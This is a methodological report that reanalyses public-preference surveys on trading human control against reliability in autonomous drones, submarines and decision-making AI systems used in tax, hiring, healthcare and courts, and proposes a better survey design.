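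Participants also understood some of the features differently. One wanted the emergency communication system in case of friendly fire. Another chose it because phones and internet had failed during bushfires at home, a concern that has little to do with drone targeting.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues interpret the operator group as people who distrust technology and prefer solutions that involve human judgment, partly because video recordings were this group's second choice. This is weak evidence, since the no-operator group bought video slightly more often (42% against 38%). The operator group's lower demand for spare batteries (29% against 45%) fits their interpretation better. However, more of the operator group supported autonomous targeting (46%) than opposed it (42%), so many people who bought an operator had no general objection to it.

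### From the submarine to the drone

Human-assisted decisions for the drone were chosen by 28% of all participants. The rate was 23% among those who had given the submarine no human control, so it must have been about 30% among those who had given it some. Some of the 23% surely wanted more control over a machine that can kill, but the figure means little without the comparison to other participants.

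The two sets of people differ by only 7 percentage points, a correlation of roughly 0.07. A person's choice about control of the submarine therefore barely predicts their choice about the drone. People may judge each machine separately, but the correlation could also be this low if many people chose carelessly or if the two tasks measured different things.

The tasks differ in several ways. Only the drone is meant to kill people. Submarine designers used sliders with small first steps, while drone designers had to either include a feature fully or leave it out. Designers weighed human control against six other features for the drone and three for the submarine. The submarine screen showed which value each slider served, but drone designers had to click an information button to find out. The submarine task also came first.

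The differences are large enough to reverse the result. If any amount of human control counts, 68% wanted it for the submarine and 28% for the drone, which would mean that Australians are more willing to give up human control over bombing than over mine clearing. If only the submarine settings that always require permission count, the figures are 7% for the submarine and 28% for the drone. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences, and for this comparison they rely mainly on people's written reasons. They recommend that future studies vary either the technology or the set-up, but not both.

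### The reasons people gave

Participants explained their choices in writing. Two researchers separately coded the explanations of the first 300 people, settled their differences, and applied the resulting codes to those of 700 people. They report that some reasons came up "frequently" but give no counts, so the explanations are better evidence of the kinds of reasons people had than of how common each was.

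People who bought batteries and sensors for the submarine wrote mostly about completing its mission. They wanted it to stay out for days and find its way home, since a lost submarine costs money and could fall into enemy hands. The researchers conclude that these people hoped to prevent accidental harm to humans. That may be true of some, but the explanations the researchers quote for batteries and extra sensors are about missions, costs and damage to the craft.

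Their trust in the machine was conditional. One participant accepted autonomy "as long as the device is reliable and sensitive", and thought it was probably preferable in that case. Another wrote, "I had better sensitivity and reliability, so it doesn't need personal input." These people treated reliability and human control as substitutes.

People who added some human control to the submarine worried about malfunctions, hackers and poor judgment by the software. Participants worried that the drone would hit the wrong people, and one wanted to be sure that the supposed attacker "isn't a party boat or something". The researchers had presented human control as valuable in itself, as personal autonomy is, but participants justified it by the need to catch mistakes or hold someone accountable.

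This makes the two sides more alike than their designs suggest. A person who chooses sensors and a person who chooses an operator may both want to prevent mistakes and disagree only about how. If so, a sufficiently accurate drone might satisfy the second person without an operator. But a more capable machine would hardly reassure some of those who chose maximum human control. One wrote, "I 100% disagree with full automation," and others feared that machines would get out of control or take over the world.

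Participants often argued from the stakes and reached opposite conclusions about the two machines. Because the drone carries bombs over places where people live, they thought a human should make sure that no innocent people die. The submarine works deep underwater, where one participant said a wrong decision is "not that big of an issue".

Other reasons were specific to Australia. People who bought local parts mentioned jobs, the country's distance from its suppliers and doubts about its allies. A few referred to the war in Ukraine, which had been going on for about a year when the survey began. The features' popularity may therefore differ in a country with close neighbours or in a more peaceful year.

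Many participants enjoyed having to compromise. Others thought the subject was too technical for ordinary people. In the Dutch flood study, participants who felt this way could hand the decision to an expert, but the Australian paper mentions no similar option. One participant accused the researchers of trying to prove that people don't want autonomous drones, though the study's funding might lead one to expect the opposite bias.

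### What the opponents designed

The paper's abstract highlights that a third of participants opposed autonomous military systems when asked directly, yet produced many different designs with varying amounts of human control. These responses may be consistent, because the 33% combines two different answers. Of all participants, 25% opposed technologies that can detect and strike a target unless they do it better than humans, and 8% opposed them even then. About three in four opponents therefore based their objection on performance, and some may have decided that a drone with 98% accuracy was good enough.

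Multiplying the published size of each submarine group by the published share of opponents in it gives a rough estimate of what the opponents designed. For example, opponents in the mixed group made up about 23% of all participants (0.69 × 33%). The table shows how opponents and supporters were distributed across the groups.

| | Mixed group | Battery group | Permission group | Unchanged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
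| Opponents of autonomous targeting | 68% | 11% | 13% | 9% |
| Supporters | 70% | 18% | 5% | 7% |

Opponents were more likely than supporters to be in the permission group, but almost as many opponents put batteries first as put permission first. Most opponents, like most supporters, bought a little of everything.

A similar calculation for the drone suggests that about 34% of people who had opposed autonomous targeting chose human-assisted decisions, compared with 25% of supporters. On this estimate, about two-thirds of opponents designed a drone without this feature. The calculation assumes that opponents and supporters in the same group made the same choices.

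They may have wanted other things more. Opponents also have reasons to skip the operator that are unrelated to trust in the drone. Someone who thinks the weapon is wrong in itself may not think an operator's approval makes it right. Some participants, for instance, thought the possibility of error disqualified the drone altogether, and they wanted video recordings so that somebody could be held accountable for what it did.

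The paper does not separately report the designs of the 8% who objected however good the technology might be. This is not the permission group, which is the same size but includes many people (46%) who did not oppose autonomous targeting at all. To find out what the firm opponents prefer, researchers would have to let them choose not to build the drone.

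## Testing whether the two demands come from the same people

The tight budget in the Australian submarine task could have split people who want both features into separate battery and permission groups. To find out whether the same people want reliability and human control, a researcher estimates how strongly each respondent wants each feature, then correlates the two estimates across respondents. The researcher also works out what correlation the survey method would produce by itself if people's preferences for the two features were unrelated, because only the difference between the two correlations is evidence about the public.

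The last step can reverse the conclusion, because ratings push the correlation up and budgets push it down.

### What the survey method adds

Some people rate almost everything highly. Kreitchmann, Abad and Sorrel (2021), in *A genetic algorithm for optimal assembly of pairwise forced-choice questionnaires*, explain that habits such as agreeing with any statement, or giving answers that sound good, add shared variation to ratings. As an invented example, suppose that people's wishes for control and for reliability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. Generous marking adds the same amount to both of a person's ratings, and this amount differs between people with a variance of 0.5. Each rating then has a variance of 1.5, of which 0.5 is shared, so the ratings correlate at 0.5 / 1.5 = +0.33. In a survey like the Danish one, where nearly everyone called everything important, a positive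 correlation would therefore be weak evidence that the same people want both.

A budget has the opposite effect. Suppose a survey offers *n* equally popular features and everyone picks exactly *k* of them at random. Score each pick as 1 and each omission as 0. Let *v* be the variance of one feature's scores and *c* the covariance between any two features. Everyone's scores add up to *k*, so the total is the same for every person and its variance is zero. The variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and all the covariances, counting each pair twice:

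*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*c* = 0

The correlation, *c* / *v*, is therefore −1 / (*n* − 1), whatever the number of picks. With seven features it is −0.17, with four it is −0.33, and with two it is −1. In the overlapping population described at the start, the wishes for control and reliability correlate at +0.6. But if people in either that population or the split one had to pick exactly one of the two features, each population's picks would correlate at −1.

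Seven features make 21 possible pairs, so if everyone picks two at random, 4.8% of people will pick any given pair. If choosing one feature had no effect on the chance of choosing the other, the share would be 2/7 × 2/7, or 8.2%.

Psychologists know this formula from personality tests that make people choose between statements. Kreitchmann and colleagues give it for tests scored the traditional way, by counting how often a person picks each trait. According to *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*, a study of one such test, this scoring is especially misleading when the true correlations are positive.

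Random error pulls correlations towards zero. If only half of the variation in each estimate reflects a lasting preference and the rest is random error, a true correlation of +0.4 shows up as +0.2. A weak correlation can therefore mean that two preferences are unrelated or that the survey measured them badly.

### The drone purchases, recalculated

Participants in the three groups of the Australian drone task bought an average of 1.86, 1.95 and 2.07 of the seven features on offer. This is close to picking a fixed number, so the baseline correlation of −0.17 should roughly apply. The Australian paper doesn't report the correlation between buying spare batteries and buying human-assisted decisions, so the figures that follow are this report's own calculations from the group shares.

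Nobody in the no-operator group bought human-assisted decisions, and nobody in the emergency group bought batteries. Anyone who bought both must belong to the operator group, which made up 19% of participants. In that group 99% bought the operator and 29% bought batteries. If the two purchases were independent within the group, 0.19 × 0.99 × 0.29 = 5.5% of all participants bought both. Across all three groups the shares come to 31.6% for batteries and 28.5% for human assistance, so unrelated purchases would have given 9.0%. The correlation is

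(0.055 − 0.090) / √(0.316 × 0.684 × 0.285 × 0.715) = −0.17

The assumption of independence barely affects this result. Since 99% of the operator group bought the operator, between 28% and 29% of the group must have bought both features, so the correlation is between −0.17 and −0.18.

Random picks would have produced about the same figure. But the formula assumes that all features are equally popular and that everyone makes a fixed number of picks, and neither is exactly true here. A second check compares batteries with the other features that competed with human assistance for the same money. The middle column of the table assumes that purchases were independent within the emergency group, and the last column assumes that nobody in that group could afford a third feature.

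| Feature | Correlation with human-assisted decisions | The same, if nobody in the emergency group bought three features |
|---|---|---|
| Video recordings | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| Emergency communication | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Geographical restriction | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Clasp for spreading seed | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Spare batteries | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Swarm mode | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| **Average** | **−0.11** | **−0.15** |

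Batteries competed with human assistance slightly more than the average feature did, by 0.02 to 0.06, and slightly less than swarm mode did. Prices could explain a gap this small, because two expensive features seldom fit into one budget. The Australian researchers did not publish what each feature cost.

The drone purchases give little reason to think that people who want a long-lasting drone and people who want a human operator are opposing camps. They also don't show that the two groups are the same people. The correlation is near the baseline, as one would expect if the two preferences were unrelated, so knowing whether someone wants an operator would barely help a designer predict whether they want batteries.

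The submarine results are harder to use because they depend heavily on whether the 9% who left the sliders almost untouched really wanted neither feature. Across the four groups, weighted by size, the average battery and control settings correlate at −0.32, or at −0.77 if that group is excluded. Even −0.77 would be weak evidence of a split, since it is based on only three group averages, and the groups were selected to differ from one another.

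### How clustering finds groups, and how it can invent them

A correlation summarizes the whole public in one number. Clustering methods sort respondents into groups, which are easier to describe but also easier to misinterpret.

Latent class analysis, which the Australian team used, assumes that the public consists of a few hidden groups and that each group has its own probability of giving each answer. The probability of a complete set of answers is

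P(answers) = Σ<sub>g</sub> (share of group *g*) × (product of the probabilities of each answer in group *g*)

For example, 45% of the no-operator group bought batteries and 42% bought video recordings, so under the model, 0.45 × 0.42 = 19% of that group should have bought both. Software searches for the group sizes and probabilities that make the observed answers most likely. It also estimates each respondent's probability of belonging to each group.

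Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if answers are unrelated within each group, an assumption called local independence. *Beyond Local Independence* (2026) warns that ignoring dependence within groups can distort the estimates and the assignment of people to groups. Extra groups can account for the dependence, but they may not correspond to different kinds of people. *Dependent Latent Class Models* (2022) gives an example in which dependence between two questions doubles the number of groups.

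A budget breaks local independence because every purchase leaves less money for the next one. In another calculation made for this report, 1,980 identical people each pick two of seven features at random. The analysis should find one group, but a description with two groups, one that always buys the first feature and one that never does, fits the data better because it captures part of the dependence. The better fit lowers the Bayesian information criterion by 354 points and the eight extra parameters raise it by only 61, so the two-group description wrongly scores better. Adding a third group that never buys the first feature and always buys the second improves the score by another 237 points.

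The Australian drone groups look rather like this, since emergency communication and human-assisted decisions were each chosen by all or nearly all of one group and none of another. The Australian model also included background questions, so each extra group added 42 parameters instead of eight, but a two-group model would still fit better than a one-group model even if the people were identical. In the actual data, the three-group model fit better than the two-group model by only 23 points (15,143 against 15,166).

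The drone groups still seem to reflect some real differences in opinion. Supporters of autonomous targeting made up 59% of the no-operator group and 46% of the operator group, a difference that random picking would be unlikely to produce. The budget has probably made the differences in opinion look sharper than they are.

K-means clustering is simpler and assigns each respondent to exactly one group. It treats each respondent as a point, whose coordinates might be that person's part-worths. The researcher chooses the number of groups, *k*. The software places *k* centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group. Schubert (2022) points out in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* that the result always has exactly *k* groups, which falsely suggests that the clustering succeeded.

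Many researchers choose the number of groups, *k*, by plotting the remaining error against *k* and looking for a bend, or "elbow", after which adding groups barely reduces the error. Schubert found that these plots look much alike for data with three clear groups and for data with none. For points drawn from a single bell-shaped cloud, every elbow rule Schubert tried gave at least three groups, while a corrected version of the Bayesian information criterion gave one.

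A safer approach is to compare the groups with those found in shuffled data. *Community detection in subject-subject networks from psychometrics data* (2026) does this for 14 psychological questionnaires. The procedure shuffles the scores on each trait separately among respondents, which preserves how common each score is but breaks the links between traits. It then searches for groups again and compares the real and shuffled data in four tests. A standard questionnaire on the "big five" personality traits passed three of the tests. A 240-question personality inventory and a short empathy questionnaire passed none.

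For a budget task, ordinary shuffling would create baskets that exceed the budget. The researcher should instead generate random baskets that fit the budget and match each feature's popularity. If the random baskets produce groups as distinct as those in the real data, the real groups come from the budget limit.

### Five groups of Germans and a tax-fraud detector

In *AI-Ethics by Design*, Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021) studied a civilian system and used ratings instead of a budget. In March 2021 they showed members of a German online panel eight cards, each describing an AI system that looks for tax fraud. Each card listed seven features, marked with a green tick or a red cross, and respondents rated how much they liked the system from 1 to 7.

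Two of the features are close to this report's subject. "Accuracy" meant the system works almost without errors, so it measures correct decisions and not endurance, as the Australian batteries did. "Machine autonomy" meant no human supervision, so a tick meant less human control. Kieslich and colleagues expected that some people might like this, because a human tax inspector can be biased or corrupt. (Their paper sometimes calls the feature "limited machine autonomy", which suggests the opposite of what respondents read.) The other five were explanations for those accused, fairness, security against hackers, privacy, and the tax authority's responsibility for damage.

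The researchers estimated seven part-worths for each person and then grouped them using k-means clustering on those estimates. The elbow plot suggested either five or eleven groups, and they chose five for ease of interpretation. The table uses shortened group names. Education is scored from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and trust in AI from 1 to 10.

| Group | Share | Average age | Education | Trust in AI |
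|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants human supervision | 14% | 49.5 | 2.24 | 5.50 |
| Wants accuracy and fairness | 15% | 40.5 | 2.60 | 6.38 |
| Wants security, privacy and accountability | 15% | 46.3 | 2.34 | 5.91 |
| Wants everything | 31% | 44.9 | 2.49 | 6.05 |
| Indifferent | 24% | 49.5 | 2.13 | 5.57 |

The supervision and accuracy groups differ on average. The supervision group is nine years older, less educated and less trusting of AI. It also sees more risk in AI and accepts it in fewer areas of life (3.6 out of 14, against 5.2). But the groups overlap a lot. If ages follow a bell curve in both groups, a random member of the supervision group is older than a random member of the accuracy group about 65% of the time.

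The supervision group doesn't differ significantly from the indifferent group on any of the seven characteristics the researchers compared, so age, education and trust don't distinguish people who insist on human supervision from people who hardly mind how the system works. Answering habits may also have affected the results. Kreitchmann and colleagues cite evidence that the habit of agreeing is more common among older people and people with less schooling. The supervision and indifferent groups were the oldest and least educated, and gave the cards the highest average ratings.

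Kieslich and colleagues also removed 104 people who had given all eight cards the same rating, which was reasonable because their method needs differences between ratings. But some of these people may not have cared about any of the features, and they belong in a count of who wants both, one or neither. With them included, the supervision group's share falls from 14% to 13%.

### The card with every box ticked

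Each feature's part-worth is the average rating of the four cards with a tick for that feature minus the average rating of the four with a cross, so readers can recalculate it from the published group averages. The average part-worth of "no human supervision" was +0.32, which suggests that Germans slightly preferred a tax-fraud detector without a human supervisor. The other six averages were higher, ranging from +0.57 for explanations to +0.80 for accountability.

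Seven of the eight cards had three ticks each, and the eighth had all seven. That card was the only complete system on offer, and it scored 5.30 on average, compared with 2.84 for the others. Because its score counts in favor of every feature, each additional point it received raised all seven part-worths by a quarter of a point, including the one for no supervision.

The table gives this report's recalculation for each group. Its last column compares cards without supervision to cards with it, leaving out the complete card.

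| Group | Accuracy | No supervision | No supervision, leaving out the complete card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants human supervision | −0.43 | −1.03 | −0.95 |
| Wants accuracy and fairness | +1.35 | +0.08 | −0.86 |
| Wants security, privacy and accountability | +0.63 | +0.15 | −0.78 |
| Wants everything | +1.01 | +1.05 | −0.02 |
| Indifferent | +0.34 | +0.40 | +0.17 |
| **Everyone** | **+0.64** | **+0.32** | **−0.35** |

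The average preference changes sign when the complete card is left out, but this doesn't prove that Germans wanted supervision. The remaining cards without supervision had two other features ticked, while those with supervision had three, so the −0.35 also reflects the loss of one other feature. This figure means that people valued an average other feature 0.35 points more than the absence of a supervisor. Any conclusion about whether they liked or disliked supervision itself depends on the complete card.

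That card's score doesn't fit the model behind the part-worths, in which every tick adds a fixed amount. The group that wanted everything gave the three-tick cards an average of 2.07. No rating can be below 1, so three ticks added at most 1.07 points, or 0.36 each. At that rate, the complete card, with seven ticks, should have scored at most 3.5, but the group gave it 6.34. These people apparently rewarded the card for being complete. Correcting for this in their group alone reduces the national average for no supervision from +0.32 to at most +0.09.

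The complete card also distorts the comparison between people. A group that strongly preferred this card automatically gets high part-worths for both accuracy and no supervision. This inflates the correlation between the two, which is +0.70 across the five groups, weighted by size. The corresponding correlation between wanting accuracy and wanting supervision, −0.70, is therefore weaker evidence of two camps than it appears.

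Leaving out the complete card changes the +0.70 to −0.07, but that estimate is distorted too. The seven remaining cards all have three ticks, so each group's seven differences add up to zero, which brings back the budget effect and its baseline of −0.17. With only five groups, −0.07 is indistinguishable from that baseline.

Using so few cards causes two further problems. First, eight ratings are just enough to calculate seven part-worths and a starting level, so the model fits everyone perfectly, including people who answered at random. If a person's ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, each of their part-worths has a standard error of 0.71, which is larger than all the national averages except the one for accountability. These errors largely cancel out in an average over 1,099 people, but the k-means groups depend on the individual scores.

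Second, the design can't separate the effect of a single feature from the combined effect of certain pairs. On the four cards without supervision, security and accuracy were either both ticked or both crossed. If people especially like systems that are both secure and accurate, the calculation counts this as a preference for no supervision. The same problem may explain why the supervision group seems to dislike accuracy. Every card with supervision had a tick for exactly one of security and accuracy, so the group may just have cared more about hackers than about errors.

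The German study shows that people differ in which features they respond to, and that a minority reacted strongly against unsupervised AI. The study can't establish whether that minority cares less about accuracy than other people do.

### A survey that could settle the question

The test should first split "reliability" into at least two features: the share of missions the machine completes and the share of its decisions that are correct. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe an expert session before the Australian survey in which participants asked that the bomb-dropping drone demonstrate that it hits only its intended targets. The survey didn't let respondents choose greater accuracy. The experts also saw a tension between keeping a human in the loop and responding quickly, so response time should vary separately from human control. Otherwise the results can't distinguish people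 who find operators too slow from people who trust the machine more.

Each person also has to make many choices, perhaps 12 to 16, with prices and features that vary at random. Some choices should set one feature against the other. For example, two minehunters might have the same price, but one needs an operator's approval before each detonation and completes 85% of its missions, while the other needs no approval and completes 95%. Like the either-or scale, these choices can't separate people who want both features from people who want neither.

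A better statistical model doesn't fully solve this problem. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, tested a model in which people choose the option with the greatest hidden appeal, which depends on their traits. The model also estimates the correlations between traits. In simulations where every statement indicated more of a trait, each person's estimated trait scores remained partly dependent on one another, even with 30 traits. Choices between such statements give good estimates of the differences between a person's traits but little information about their sum.

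The reason is visible in a short identity. Let *a* be the value a person places on human control and *b* the value they place on reliability. Across the population,

Var(*a* + *b*) − Var(*a* − *b*) = 4 Cov(*a*, *b*)

Choices between the two features give information about *a* − *b*. Estimating the covariance also requires information about *a* + *b*, so some questions should offer a choice between a machine with both features and a cheaper basic machine. For example, if *a* + *b* has a variance of 3 and *a* − *b* has a variance of 1, the covariance of *a* and *b* is 0.5. If *a* and *b* vary equally, each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is +0.5. Respondents should also be able to choose no machine at all.

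The analysis should estimate the correlation directly from all the choices instead of first scoring each person and then correlating the scores. In such a model, the value of a design to person *i* is

*V*<sub>i</sub> = *a*<sub>i</sub> × (operator approval) + *b*<sub>i</sub> × (missions completed) − price

with further terms for accuracy and response time. The model assumes that *a*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> vary across the population with some correlation ρ, and estimates ρ while allowing for random error in each choice. Measuring value in money also helps with a less obvious problem. Careful people choose more consistently than careless ones, and in a standard choice model this makes all their part-worths larger, which pushes the correlation up.

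Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should run the whole survey on simulated respondents, with ρ set to −0.5, 0 and +0.5 in turn. If the analysis doesn't return roughly those values, the survey needs more choices or different ones. The run with ρ at 0 also provides the baseline for that combination of prices, features and questions.

A sample the size of the Australian one would probably be large enough. With 2,000 people and perfectly measured preferences, the margin of error for a correlation near zero is about ±0.04. If half of the variation in each person's estimates is due to chance, correcting for it roughly doubles the margin to ±0.09. That is narrow enough to tell whether people split into two camps or the two demands are unrelated.

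The estimate of ρ then gives the share of the public willing to pay for both features. If both preferences follow a bell curve and half the public would pay the asking price for each feature, that share is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

| Correlation between the two preferences (ρ) | Would pay for both | Would pay for only one | Would pay for neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| −0.5 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
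| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| +0.5 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| +0.8 | 40% | 20% | 40% |

The first and last rows closely match the split and overlapping populations of 100 people described at the start. The yes-or-no answers in those populations correlated at −0.6 and +0.6, weaker than the −0.8 and +0.8 in these rows, because a yes or no doesn't record how strongly a person wants something.

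## Measuring how much error people accept to keep a human deciding

A conjoint experiment can estimate how many extra mistakes people would accept to have a person decide, if it varies who decides separately from how often the system makes mistakes. A correlation can show whether the same people want reliability and human control, but not how much of one they would give up for the other.

### How choices become an exchange rate

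Many conjoint experiments report an average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability that people choose a system when one feature changes and the others vary at random. Unlike a part-worth, which measures liking, the AMCE measures choices directly.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that minehunters differ only in the share of mines they miss and in whether an operator must approve each detonation. Respondents see random pairs and choose each type this often:

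| | Misses 10% of mines | Misses 30% of mines |
|---|---|---|
| Operator must approve | 75% | 45% |
| No approval needed | 55% | 25% |

Approval raises the figure by 20 points in both columns, so its AMCE is 0.20. Cutting the share of missed mines from 30% to 10% raises the figure by 30 points in both rows, or 0.015 per percentage point. Dividing 0.20 by 0.015 gives about 13, so approval raises a minehunter's popularity as much as cutting its share of missed mines by 13 percentage points.

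An AMCE can be positive even when most people would rather not have the feature. Suppose 60% of people choose the vehicle that misses a smaller share of mines and, if the shares are equal, the one that needs no approval. The other 40% choose the vehicle that needs approval and use missed mines only to break ties. In random pairs of different vehicles, approval lowers the first group's probability of choosing a vehicle by 0.33 and raises the second group's by 0.67. The AMCE of approval is then 0.6 × (−0.33) + 0.4 × 0.67 = +0.07.

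### Nineteen points of wrongful rejections

The most direct measurement comes from hiring. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed each of 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. Each system wrongly rejected about 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The AI either decided alone, made suggestions to a human who decided, or screened applications and left a human to decide among those that passed. The systems also differed in which of four safeguards they offered: a meaningful explanation, the option to request human evaluation from the start (an opt-out), human review after a rejection (an appeal), and an independent audit for bias.

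Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised applicants' probability of choosing a system by 0.285, or about 0.014 per percentage point. The last column of the table uses that rate to convert each effect into percentage points of error.

| Feature | Effect on the probability of choice | Equivalent cut in wrongful rejections |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides (either version) | 0.272 | 19 points |
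| Appeal | 0.156 | 11 points |
| Opt-out | 0.129 | 9 points |
| Explanation | 0.128 | 9 points |
| Bias audit | 0.068 | 5 points |

The published averages also allow a more direct check, because they imply how often applicants chose each combination of decision-maker and error rate.

| | 10% wrongly rejected | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides | 74% | 60% | 44% |
| The AI decides alone | 45% | 31% | 20% |

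An AI that decided alone and wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants was about as popular as a system in which a human decided and 30% were wrongly rejected (45% against 44%). Applicants were apparently willing to triple their risk of wrongful rejection to have a human decide.

Wang and colleagues warn, however, that such effects are not marginal rates of substitution, meaning how much of one thing a person would give up for another and be as satisfied as before. The 19 points come from a ratio of two averages, and very different populations can produce the same ratio. For example, a human decision might raise the probability of choice by 0.50 for half the applicants, while the 20-point cut in errors raises it by only 0.10. At that rate, a human decision is worth 100 points of error to them, so hardly any improvement would persuade them to accept the machine. For the other half, the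 two effects might be 0.044 and 0.47, which makes a human decision worth about 2 points. The averages would still be the published 0.272 and 0.285, although neither half values a human decision at 19 points.

The applicants probably weren't that divided. The researchers compared how often each applicant chose systems with a human and systems without one. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.30. Chance alone would have produced 0.27 if everyone had shared the same preference, and the two imaginary halves would have produced about 0.35. 77% of applicants chose systems with a human more often, but eight choices are too few to classify a person reliably, so the other 23% didn't necessarily prefer the machine.

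The study's choices were also hypothetical. Applicants could not reject both systems, and the safeguards took no time or effort to use, whereas a real appeal does. How strongly people favoured humans in the pairs was only weakly correlated with whether they said they would apply to, or withdraw from, an employer that uses AI (at most 0.14 in either direction). An employer therefore can't use the 19 points to predict how many applicants it would lose.

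### The range on the screen

Danes appear to value human involvement far more highly. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 Danes to choose twelve times among three AI systems for hospital use, with the option of choosing none. They report each feature's importance, which is roughly the difference in part-worth (estimated value to respondents) between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of these differences for all features. Whether a physician or the system was responsible for the decision accounted for 46.8% of the total, compared with 27.3% for explanation, 14.8% for testing for discrimination, and only 6.6% for performance.

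Performance scored low largely because the survey included no system that performed worse than a physician. Its systems made decisions that were "equally good", somewhat better or significantly better. Ploug and colleagues assumed that no hospital would introduce a worse system, and they acknowledge that including one would probably have increased the weight of performance. The average part-worths for performance ranged from −0.319 for "equally good" to 0.267 for "significantly better", a gap of 0.586, compared with 3.8 for responsibility. If the survey had included a system worse than a physician and its part-worth had been −2.0, the weight of performance would have risen from about 7% to 24% without any change in people's preferences.

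The wording also means the answers can't show how many extra errors people would accept to keep a human deciding, because one person may take "significantly better" to mean one more correct diagnosis in a hundred and another may take it to mean twenty.

A repeat of the survey in Singapore used the same three performance levels, so it has the same limitation. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, found that among 596 respondents, responsibility had 31.5% of the weight and performance about 9%.

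Performance mattered most in an American experiment that did include poor systems. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 adults to imagine an AI diagnosing a rash from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits and chose one visit from each pair. The table shows the effects of performance relative to an AI that was worse than a general practitioner.

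| Feature of the visit | Effect on the probability of choice |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | 0.325 |
| AI about the same as a specialist | 0.248 |
| AI about the same as a general practitioner | 0.191 |
| A clinician is present | 0.184 |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, but the Danish survey covered only the upper part of this scale. Over that range, improving the AI from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist adds 0.325 − 0.191 = 0.134, which is less than the 0.184 for a clinician's presence. So in both the Danish and American surveys, once the AI was as good as an ordinary doctor, people cared more about the doctor's role than about further improvement. The gap was much wider in Denmark, perhaps because a doctor who is responsible for a decision offers more than one who is only present.

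Another American experiment shows that evidence of an AI's greater accuracy persuades some people but not everyone. *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) found that 52.9% of respondents chose a human doctor over an AI clinic. When the doctor in the scenario told respondents that studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists, the odds of choosing the AI rose by 48%. An increase of that size would turn an even split into about 60% for the AI.

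Giving respondents numerical error rates does not remove the problem of range. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) surveyed about 9,000 Americans about either releasing defendants before trial or approving bank loans. Each respondent saw ten pairs of decision-makers with randomly chosen results. One result measured harm to society, as the share of mistakenly released defendants who committed a crime or the share of borrowers who defaulted. The others were the rates at which the decision-maker wrongly jailed low-risk defendants or refused loans to low-risk applicants, given separately for white people and minorities.

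About a third of respondents compared a human with an algorithm in every choice. The two performed equally well on average, but these respondents favored the judge over the algorithm by 7.6 percentage points (about 54% to 46%) and the bank manager by 4.3 points. Bansak and Paulson calculate that the crime rate would have to be 8 points lower under an algorithm than under a judge for the two to be equally popular. For loans, their published effects imply that a default rate about 1 point lower would be enough.

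Crime rates in the survey ran from 10% to 50%, while default rates ran only from 0% to 10%, so the results don't show that people value a human judge eight times as much as a human bank manager. Each additional percentage point of crime lowered the probability of choice by 0.011, and each additional point of default lowered it by 0.043. Over the whole range, the two effects are almost identical, at 0.44 for crime (40 × 0.011) and 0.43 for defaults (10 × 0.043). The other effects are also roughly equal over the whole range. For example, wrongful decisions about white people had an effect of 0.24 for jail and 0.26 for loans.

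Respondents seem to have judged each number by where it fell among the numbers they saw. If the job seekers did the same, they would have accepted far fewer points of extra error to keep a human deciding if the systems had wrongly rejected 1%, 2% or 3% of qualified applicants. In the extreme case, the figure would fall from 19 points to about 2. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning respondents to see a narrow or wide range of error rates. Until they do, designers should not apply the 19-point figure to a system that errs far less often than those in the survey.

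The preference for humans was also much stronger in the hiring study. The published effects imply that, when only one of the two systems included a human, applicants chose the one with a human about three-quarters of the time, compared with 54% for the judge. One likely reason is that applicants were choosing a system that would evaluate them, while Bansak and Paulson's respondents were choosing decision-makers for other people. Another is that the hiring systems combined a human with an AI, so applicants could have a person involved without giving up the machine.

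### Who wants the human

Bansak and Paulson's respondents disagreed about who should decide, but largely agreed about what counts as good performance. In the pretrial survey, about 40% of the people who chose between humans and algorithms thought that, in the real world, judges were better both at keeping crime low and at treating racial groups equally, and this group chose the judge 63% of the time. About a third thought algorithms were better on both counts, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Republicans favoured the judge by 12.7 points and Democrats by 4.5. Across parties, races and levels of education, crime or default rates affected people's choices most, followed by wrongful decisions and, last, equality between racial groups.

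This is evidence against the idea that people who want a human to decide care less about results. But it comes from averages for large groups, so it can't show whether the individuals who most favour humans are also the most sensitive to errors.

The Danish survey gives a similar impression. More educated people gave performance more weight, with a part-worth of 0.659 for the most educated group and 0.179 for the least. Younger people, men and city dwellers also gave it somewhat more weight, as did people with high hopes for AI (a correlation of 0.24) and, more surprisingly, people who feared it (0.17). Perhaps both groups expected AI to have large effects and so cared more about how well it worked. Support for a responsible physician barely varied. Its part-worth was 1.940 in the most rural areas and 1.792 in the most urban, and it did not differ significantly by age, sex, education or attitude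 to AI. Even the Danes who cared most about performance apparently still wanted a doctor to be responsible.

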